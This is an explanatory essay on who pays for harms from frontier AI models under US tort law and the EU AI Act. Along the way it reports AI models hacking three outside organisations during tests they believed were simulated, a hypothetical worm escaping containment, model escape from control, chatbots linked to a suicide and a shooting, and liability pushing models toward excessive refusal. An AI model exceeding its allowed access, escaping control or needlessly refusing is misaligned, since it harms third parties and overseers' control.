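# Liability for harms from frontier AI models under US state tort law and EU law: where the gaps lie

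## How injured people are compensated in the United States and the EU

Liability law determines who pays when an AI model injures a person or damages property. In the United States, injured people rely mostly on state tort law, which judges apply case by case. (A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages.) The European Union has a statute on AI, the AI Act, but it works mainly through duties on companies and fines for breaking them. People injured in the EU have to seek compensation under product liability law and the ordinary civil law of a member state.

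### The models and the harms

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators often use the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in. California's transparency statute, enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The EU's nearest term is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the European Commission uses "systemic risks" to mean risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given moment. The presumption that a model belongs in this class starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure, and the Commission can add further models by decision (European Commission, *Article 51* of the AI Act). These thresholds determine which companies have special safety duties,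 but a person hurt by a smaller model can bring the same tort claim.

A developer is the company that trains and releases a model (the AI Act's term is "provider"). A deployer is a person or company that uses the model in its own work or service. The injured person may have dealt with the developer, the deployer, or neither.

Sometimes the victim is the user. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed an intense bond with a chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), she argues that the chatbot's human-like design and lack of safeguards contributed to his decline. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2025.

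Other suits come from people who never used the model. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and the widow of a man he killed alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the same shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

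An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can also cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The prompt described the tests as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI had disclosed a similar break-in about a week earlier. None of Anthropic's three victims had noticed anything, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026), and victims who don't know they were harmed won't sue for compensation.

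California's statute sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A catastrophe may therefore start with a user's misuse or an agent's own act. Its size creates a separate legal problem because the loss can exceed the developer's total assets.

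### Claims in the United States

American tort law is largely state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed most of its principles, case by case. State legislatures can change it, and Congress can displace it through preemption (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). The fifty states therefore have separate but closely related bodies of rules. States differ on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024) think they could split in the same way over the misuse of AI.

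Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the main basis for claims, and it makes a person liable for the harm it causes. A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. A hypothetical case from van der Merwe and his co-authors helps show how these elements work. Researchers at a developer are assessing a new model and prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines.

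Duty is easy to establish here. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, so the owner of a ruined machine doesn't need a contract with the developer to show that the developer owed a duty. Duty is harder to establish when the complaint is that a company failed to stop, or warn about, someone else's crime, and part of OpenAI's defence in Florida concerns this kind of duty.

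Breach means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Courts weigh the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of guarding against it. In the worm case, the lawyers would argue about how other developers contain such tests and what better containment would have cost. Departing from industry safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, and violating a statute meant to prevent that sort of harm is often stronger evidence. But a developer that has obeyed every regulation can usually still be found negligent, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

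Courts recognise injury to a person or to property as grounds for compensation, but they are more reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, such as lost revenue. A clinic whose equipment the worm destroys therefore has a better claim than a shop that loses a week's sales because its payment company went offline. Much of the cost of harms that spread through computer networks could go uncompensated as a result.

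To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's breach, and that the breach was its proximate cause, meaning that the link between the two is close enough, usually because the harm was foreseeable. Either requirement can defeat an AI claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. And when a criminal has used the model to cause the harm, a court may treat the crime as an intervening cause that ends the developer's responsibility, unless the developer could have foreseen it.

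A second route is product liability, which makes the commercial seller of a defective product liable for the harm the defect causes. In principle, the claimant need not show carelessness. One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure the loss better than the injured consumer can. *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, an open law casebook from CALI, reprints the standard classification of defects into three kinds. This classification comes from the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, an influential summary of the case law.

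A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The casebook illustrates this with a Texas dispute over a Ford pickup whose rear axle came apart. The owner said that the failure threw him into two parked cars, while Ford said that the collision broke the axle. A jury awarded him $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had told the jurors that a breakdown alone was not enough and that they had to find a deviation from Ford's specifications. Manufacturing-defect claims will probably do little for most victims of AI, who usually object to the design that every user receives rather than to a faulty copy.

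A product's design is defective when a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. A claimant suing a chatbot company might propose, as the alternative, a version that ends conversations about self-harm and directs the user to a helpline. The same test applies to missing instructions or warnings. Because it depends on what is "foreseeable" and "reasonable", the test is much like negligence, and van der Merwe and his co-authors describe product liability as a mixture of standards whose strictness varies from state to state. Product liability also applies only to products, and in 2024 they found little case law on whether software counts as one.

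Finally, strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area.

A claimant who wins gets compensatory damages, which aim to restore the victim to their position before the harm. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a defendant who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage and may have to pay the owner $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering. Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss and serve to punish. Courts reserve them for particularly egregious conduct, and constitutional and statutory limits may restrict them. A developer that released a model despite its own engineers' warnings would be more likely to face punitive damages than one that made an honest misjudgement. The parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims, and a case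 litigated to judgment can take years.

### Claims in the European Union

The EU legislates mainly through regulations and directives, both defined in Article 288 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012). A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. A directive binds each state to a result but leaves the form and methods to the national authorities, so it has to pass into national law before it applies there, as EUR-Lex notes in its plain-language summary. The AI Act is a regulation, so developers face the same text in every member state. The revised Product Liability Directive extends product liability to software, but injured people will rely on the national statutes that implement it, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass.

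The AI Act's sanction for developers of general-purpose models is a fine, which is paid to a public authority rather than to the people harmed. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million. A court awards damages to an injured person separately, on that person's own claim.

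Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot how to clean an old boiler, follows its mistaken instructions, burns her hands and loses €8,000 in wages. The Commission finds that the provider negligently broke its duties under the AI Act and fines it €15 million. The fine goes to public funds, so she has to bring her own claim to recover her lost wages. She could also win that claim if the Commission had never investigated. Similarly, California's SB 53 carries civil penalties, but victims still have to seek compensation through tort law.

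The woman in Lyon would have a harder claim if it rested on fault. Under fault-based national rules, victims must prove a wrongful act or omission by the person who caused the damage, and a 2024 Council of the EU document on a proposed AI liability law says such rules are not suited to claims over AI. She cannot see how the provider trained or tested its model, so she would struggle to say what it did wrong. Under strict liability, she would not have to prove wrongdoing, but she would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her burns. The revised directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, takes this second approach, and the Council of the EU's text calls it "no-fault liability". The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive gives the right to compensation to natural persons, so a company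 whose network an AI agent has damaged would have to rely on national law.

### What liability is for

Liability mainly aims to compensate victims, by moving the loss to whoever ought to bear it, and to deter harm, by giving companies a reason to prevent it. (The Congressional Research Service lists punishment as a third aim, pursued in practice largely through punitive damages.) A measure can achieve one aim without the other. The €15 million fine may deter developers across Europe but pay the woman in Lyon nothing, while a generous insurance policy could compensate her in full without making the developer any more careful.

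Liability also deters less when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. If a safeguard costs $2 million and removes a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster, a developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster saves $5 million on average by installing it. A developer worth only $100 million cannot pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard saves it only $1 million on average, which is less than the safeguard costs. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award.

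People who accept both aims still disagree about how to reach them. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that judges can rely on negligence and related doctrines, which proved flexible enough for cars and cyberspace. The EU has chosen to supervise AI in advance and rely on product liability when harm occurs. A February 2026 overview by Chambers contrasts this approach with the civil liability reform that the EU had first planned. Others would make developers pay for catastrophes without proof of fault. By contrast, a California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party safety standards, according to AI Frontiers. Another proposal would cap a developer's liability and require insurance up to the cap, which would make payment more certain for most victims but leave open who bears the losses above it.

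## The view that ordinary negligence law is enough

A careless AI developer can lose a lawsuit without any new legislation. In the 2024 RAND primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey advise developers that the ordinary duty of reasonable care applies to them by default. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, has since written a much longer defence of negligence as the main tort rule for frontier AI, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the scholarship instead favours strict liability, product liability or vicarious liability (which makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs).

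Much of his argument is that negligence law covers more cases than product liability, which applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. If a developer guards its model carelessly and an insider steals it and uses it to kill people, the developer hasn't sold or distributed the model, but the victims' families can still sue for negligence. Victims can also sue for negligence when a model does damage while its developer is testing it, as in the break-ins of July 2026.

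Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence accounts better for benefits that earn the developer nothing. Suppose people ask a model about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most want to avoid an overdose, but a few will use the answer to harm themselves. A developer that had to pay for every such harm would have reason to make the model refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. Under negligence, it pays only if it wasn't justified in giving the information. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise useful AI. But a general subsidy wouldn't remove the developer's reason to block this particular answer, and Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators could design one precise enough to do so.

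Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Claimants would then have to show that the makers were careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks this can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

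### How a court decides what care was reasonable

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and a jury then usually decides whether the defendant took enough care. Under California's standard instruction, jurors apply an objective test by deciding "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, a man ignored his neighbours' warnings that his haystack might catch fire, and it later burned and damaged nearby buildings. The court held him liable even though he had honestly believed the hay was safe. A developer's sincere belief that its model was safe would likewise not be a defence.

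Judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence standard as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. A defendant who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P has to be the amount by which the precaution would lower the probability.

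Suppose that a developer can delay a release for further safety tests, at a cost of $50 million. The tests would reduce the chance that the model causes $20 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce expected harm by $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion), twice the cost of the delay. A developer that releases the model on schedule is therefore negligent.

The calculation is easy because the example supplies the numbers. If the initial risk were 0.1%, halving it would save only $10 million, and a careful company could release on schedule. The answer changes at an initial risk of 0.5%, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Car makers can work from fatality rates, but AI developers have tests of what a model can do, which are only part of what a court would need. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices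 create known biological threats. To turn that finding into a value for P, an expert witness would also have to estimate how many people would try, how often the safeguards would stop them and how many would fail in the laboratory anyway. L might be anything from a few injuries to a pandemic, and the claim that more tests would halve the risk is also a guess.

A rough comparison is sometimes enough, though. If a $200,000 filter might prevent a $20 billion harm, it is worth installing even if it reduces the probability of that harm by only one in 100,000. The formula therefore works best against a developer that skipped a cheap precaution. It gives much less guidance on a six-month delay, which is expensive and keeps a useful model from the public. Jurors don't have to do the arithmetic in either case, but without reliable figures they will depend heavily on the experts and on what other companies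 do.

### Industry custom and a company's own documents

A developer can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless. Hand also wrote the leading opinion on this point, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners negligent because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment.

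Industry custom matters more in a negligence case when the defendant has fallen below it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey warn developers against skipping common precautions, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), unless they replace them with something comparably rigorous.

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions on machinery, vehicles and other technology to see how much weight written standards carry. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case for the defendant, and breaching one was rarely enough for the claimant to win. A standard's date also affected what it could be used to prove. A Mississippi court refused to treat a 1975 engineering standard as proof of what the industry knew in 1974, while a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a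 safer design had been feasible. By the same reasoning, an AI testing standard published in 2027 would be poor evidence of what a developer should have known in 2025, but might help to show that better testing had been possible. The survey's sample is fairly small and leaves out unreported cases.

Voluntary AI standards already exist, including the Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*, state legislatures increasingly point companies to such frameworks, which lets the frameworks influence negligence findings and punitive damages awards. Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to admit the standards mainly as support for expert testimony. They see little chance that judges will treat compliance as a safe harbour, because the drafters had few accidents to learn from.

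Developers also write rules for themselves. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond, and a system card reports on the tests of a particular model. California and New York now require large developers to disclose their safety protocols, so claimants will often be able to quote a developer's own rules.

A company's own safety documents can help either side in a negligence case. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, the company answered that the model had passed thorough testing and cited its public safety scorecard. The family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. If a jury believed that, OpenAI's original plan would be evidence that it knew what proper testing required. Hurwitz and Lu found a federal court in Michigan that treated a company's internal standards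 as relevant to negligence but not decisive. A federal court in Maryland let an expert testify that a company had advertised compliance with a safety standard without testing for it.

A company that investigates a danger thoroughly can show the jury that it was diligent, but it also creates proof that it knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Its lawyers may therefore prefer vague promises and fewer tests. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of care.

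### Proving carelessness when nobody can read the model

The usual objection to negligence is that AI models are opaque, which makes it hard for a claimant to prove that someone was careless. A model is a vast array of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer, so the claimant can't point to a faulty line of code.

Ramakrishnan replies that the claimant has to prove facts about the company, and companies leave records. In a negligence case over a car's design, courts examine the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate. When an employee injures someone, courts look at how the employer hired and trained the employee, and the claimant isn't expected to explain how the employee's brain works. In the US, the claimant can also use discovery, the stage before trial at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under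 oath. She could obtain test results, internal warnings and the messages in which managers decided to release the model. Ramakrishnan expects that a victim of egregious behaviour could usually find enough evidence this way. But the search costs money, which reduces what she can expect from a settlement and may stop her from suing.

Courts can also infer fault from the accident itself. Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court could reasonably find fault without seeing the underlying data. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", and it applies to accidents that ordinarily happen because someone was negligent. The red light is an easy case, however, because everyone knows what the car should have done. A chatbot may suggest a plausible but mistaken diagnosis even if its developer was careful, since good doctors make such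 mistakes too.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to separate these cases. A model might count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort for a human, or if it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Encouraging a user to kill himself would qualify. A jury could then find for the claimant without any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Judges would still have to adopt the doctrine, although many states already allow a similar inference when an ordinary product malfunctions.

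Opacity also makes it hard to prove causation, even when the developer was plainly careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, points out that the claimant must connect the carelessness to her injury. If the developer skipped a month of testing, she has to show that the tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the developer to add a safeguard. Ramakrishnan answers that judges have often relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of good claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Other judges may be less generous, and the rule doesn't help a victim who cannot identify the model.

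For some of those victims, Lior would revive market share liability, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its share of sales. California's Supreme Court used it in 1980 for women harmed by a drug that many companies had sold in identical form. Courts have rarely extended the doctrine, and rival AI models are much less alike than the companies' versions of that drug. Lior's suggestion on foreseeability seems more practical. She argues that judges should ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, since experts have warned for years that models depart from their instructions, though they can't predict exactly how. If judges required the precise sequence of events to be foreseeable, developers could escape liability because of the unpredictability that makes their models dangerous.

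### Unsettled norms, lay juries and late rulings

It is hard to fault a company for ignoring good practice if nobody agrees on what good practice is. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* attributes lawyers' long struggle to bring negligence claims against software developers to this problem. Calo accepts that unsettled norms make claims harder to bring. But *The T.J. Hooper* shows that courts can require a precaution before an industry adopts it, and Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey think that cautious developers can help norms settle faster by publishing their methods, which claimants can then cite against less careful rivals. In October 2024, the American Law Institute approved a project to draw up principles for AI liability from existing tort doctrines, with Ramakrishnan as one of the authors. Judges often follow the institute's work, though they don't have to.

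Finding independent experts is a harder problem. Judges and jurors also rely on expert witnesses in cases about drugs and aircraft, but claimants in those cases can find specialists who don't depend on the defendant. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or used to, and some probably still own shares in those companies. Outside testing groups need the developers' permission to examine the models. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let some claimants do without an expert, but it wouldn't help in a dispute over whether a company's defences against bioweapons misuse were good enough.

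Delay also weakens the case for negligence. OpenAI released the model in the Raine suit in May 2024, and the family sued in August 2025, so a jury would have to judge decisions made fifteen months before the suit began. By the time a court gives judgment, the developer will have moved on to other models and tests. Settlements also slow the law's development. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Megan Garcia's suit in January 2026, so it won't produce a verdict on what care a chatbot company owes. Defenders of negligence reply that companies respond to the threat of a suit long before any judgment. This is plausible for familiar dangers, where a company's lawyers can guess what a jury would think. A company facing a new danger knows that it might have to pay, but has much less idea of what it should do differently.

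### Whether the developer should have built the model at all

Weil's deeper objection is that courts in negligence cases ask whether the defendant should have taken another precaution, such as a test or a filter, and rarely whether it should have undertaken the activity at all. If a developer takes every known precaution and its model still does something harmful that current science could neither predict nor prevent, Weil argues that the claimant has no case, because the developer did not omit any known precaution.

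Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law, because releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes a British judge in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), who said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk to others, it shouldn't be played there. In the cases he has found, AI developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that nobody could have prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

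These precedents establish that a court can find the decision to release negligent, but they don't make that finding likely. The claimant in *Lance* alleged that the drug was unfit for any patient, whereas a frontier model may help millions of people and endanger others. The injured woman in *Bolton* lost because the risk of a ball reaching her was so small. American judges may also rule that there is no duty when a claimant challenges the mere making of a product, because the question involves too many competing social interests. A claimant who has the choice would be wise to argue instead that a safeguard was missing.

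### Uncompensated losses and insolvent developers

Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law has a gap when a model causes only financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing doctrine gives the customer no negligence claim against the developer. He would extend the developer's duty to cover AI agents whose acts would be intentional torts or crimes if a person committed them. New York's highest court took a somewhat similar step in 2023, when it let the victim of a bank employee's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision.

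Catastrophes are a bigger problem, because they can leave a developer judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this better than strict liability does. In his example, a disaster would cost $200 billion, and the developer has $5 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of disaster, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability, moving from basic to advanced would cost the developer an extra $40 million but save it only $25 million on average (0.5% of its assets), so it would stay with basic. Under negligence, a better programme might free it from liability altogether, which he concludes is a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive one.

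His figures support only part of that conclusion. The basic programme costs the developer $10 million plus $50 million in expected losses, or $60 million in total. The developer would therefore pay $50 million for the advanced programme if that were sure to satisfy a court. But a court that followed the Hand formula would demand the comprehensive programme, because its extra $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. A developer that foresaw this and cared only about money would keep the basic programme and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

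In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed safety rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In the 2026 article he writes that such capabilities are now emerging. He still prefers negligence to the other tort rules, but he also wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, and to give independent inspectors the power to check that they do, before anyone is hurt.

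## What the EU AI Act says about liability and damages

Ramakrishnan wants inspectors who can check on developers before anyone is hurt, and the EU has already enacted something close to this. The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce their risks. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. But unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, the Act does not entitle people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules.

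### The case for supervising developers in advance

The EU began with liability reform. In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on the shortcomings of ordinary liability rules for robots that learn from experience, and a proposed directive on AI liability followed in 2022. The Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025, which left the EU with supervision before harm occurs. Chambers describes this outcome as an inversion of the original approach.

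Supervision has some clear advantages over lawsuits. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to notice the harm and sue, as a court must. It can also step in before a disaster that would bankrupt the developer and leave a damages award largely unpaid. National authorities that enforce the Act may inspect documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, whereas most European courts offer claimants nothing like American discovery.

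The Act addresses compensation briefly in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. *Recital 170*, reproduced by the European Commission, asserts that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI systems harm. This assertion is the weakest part of the legislators' case. Cristina Frattone argues in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that accidents will happen even when companies comply, that national rules on evidence and fault produce very different outcomes, and that the Act's fines may not do enough to make companies careful.

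### What developers must do, and from when

The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are the products that companies build on models. GPT-6.2 is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system.

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* gives a similar summary.

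An injured person would want the records that these duties create, such as test results and incident reports, but the developer owes them to the Commission's AI Office and the national authorities. If a chatbot's advice contributes to a death, the provider may have to report it to the AI Office, but Article 55 doesn't require the provider to tell the family anything.

The Act's rules start to apply at different times. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed a large group of them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready.

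| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Complaints under Article 85 | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
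| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The postponement doesn't affect Articles 53 and 55, so frontier developers already have their main duties, but it delays the rules that most clearly protect particular people, such as job applicants and patients. Some high-risk systems will remain exempt even after the new dates, because the rules cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without complying, unless the tool is intended for use by public authorities.

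### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Article 85 provides no compensation and doesn't guarantee a decision on the complaint. Complainants also have stronger rights under the GDPR, which lets them take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint.

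Most complaints about the major chatbots will end up with the AI Office in Brussels. Since the 2026 amendments, it alone has supervised most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it may use its powers after receiving an Article 85 complaint. The woman in Lyon who burned her hands could therefore complain about the chatbot, but the Act gives a formal right to complain about the underlying model only to companies that build on it. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has nevertheless launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate reporting channel for those companies.

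Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system's output. Someone refused a loan, for example, can ask the bank what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation could give her information she needs to sue and might otherwise never get. But the right applies against the deployer, not the developer, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15* notes that other EU or national law can restrict it. It also doesn't help people who were harmed without anyone making a decision about them. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical use before then.

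### Fines, and the evidence behind them

Article 99 of the Act sets fines for breaches involving AI systems, separate from the Article 101 fines for model providers. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the higher figure applies. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered and what the company did to mitigate it. A company under investigation therefore has some reason to compensate victims voluntarily.

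The investigation may help a victim more than the fine does. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, with the company's name and the main findings. A judge hearing a damages claim would probably take a finding of breach seriously, but wouldn't have to follow it. The AI Act has no equivalent of the competition law rule that a national court can't contradict the Commission's finding that a company joined a cartel, which lets the cartel's customers sue without proving the infringement again.

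Two of the 2026 amendments make the AI Office's work less useful to claimants. Officials may use the information they collect from a company only for the purposes of the Act, so a claimant will struggle to get the documents behind a decision. A company can also offer commitments, and the AI Office may make them binding and close the case without finding a breach. This may make a chatbot safer quickly, but it also leaves claimants with no finding to cite, which gives a company that expects damages suits an extra reason to offer commitments.

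### Harm during supervised tests

The Act does mention liability for damage in its rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which a company tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the authorities. Under Article 57, the company remains liable under EU and national law for damage that its experiments cause to third parties. But if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act.

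Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot in a sandbox and follows every instruction, and the chatbot still gives a patient advice that injures him. The company avoids a fine, but the patient can sue. Article 57 gives him no new claim, so he must still prove whatever product liability or national tort law requires. The article only prevents the company from arguing that taking part in the sandbox protects it from liability.

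Article 60 has a similar rule for companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. The 2026 amendments let member states allow such tests for AI in products like cars and aircraft, and a new Article 60a applies the same liability to those tests. These provisions do little for people harmed by frontier models, because a developer's own tests of a model's hacking ability would not normally be a sandbox project or a trial of a high-risk system.

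### Claims on behalf of many consumers

A person who loses €200 because of a chatbot's mistake won't hire a lawyer, even if a million others have lost the same amount. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue a company on behalf of a group. They can ask a court to stop an infringement and, where the law allows, to order compensation. The directive covers only the EU laws on its list. An amendment, shown in the European Commission's *Article 110*, added the AI Act to that list and has applied since 27 July 2026.

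This is the closest the Act comes to a route to damages, but it mainly changes procedure. The association still needs a rule of EU or national law that entitles the consumers to compensation. An order to stop the infringement is easier to obtain, because the association doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer suffered a loss. The procedure doesn't cover harmed businesses, because they aren't consumers.

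### Whether a breach of the Act can support a damages claim

Most victims will therefore depend on how national courts treat a breach. In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code requires a person who culpably breaks a statute intended to protect others to compensate them for the resulting damage. German courts ask whether the legislators wanted to protect individuals or a definable group, and not just the public at large. The claimant must belong to that group and have suffered the kind of harm that the statute is meant to prevent. The courts also consider whether a private claim would fit with the rest of liability law.

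The rule on protective statutes matters most for financial losses. Section 823(1), the general rule on carelessness, protects life, health, property and similar rights, but it doesn't usually cover a business's lost income. Suppose a developer skips an evaluation that Article 55 requires, criminals use its model to take a payment company offline, and a shop in Munich loses €40,000 in sales as a result. The shop's best chance against the developer is to persuade a court that Article 55 is a protective statute.

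France has no such restriction. Article 1240 of its Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and French courts generally treat the breach of a statutory duty as a fault, regardless of whom the statute protects. They also compensate lost income if the loss is certain and direct. A shop in Lyon with the same €40,000 loss could therefore rely on the missing evaluation much more easily. It would still have to prove that the evaluation would have prevented the attack, which might be just as hard as in the American cases. The law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs such claims, so the same breach of an EU regulation could make the developer liable in Lyon but not in Munich.

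The German court could ask the EU's Court of Justice to decide whom the Act protects. The Court's earlier rulings support different answers. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a German woman with defective breast implants sued the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court accepted that the EU's rules on medical devices aim to protect patients, but held that this didn't by itself give them a claim against the certifier. It left the conditions of liability to national law.

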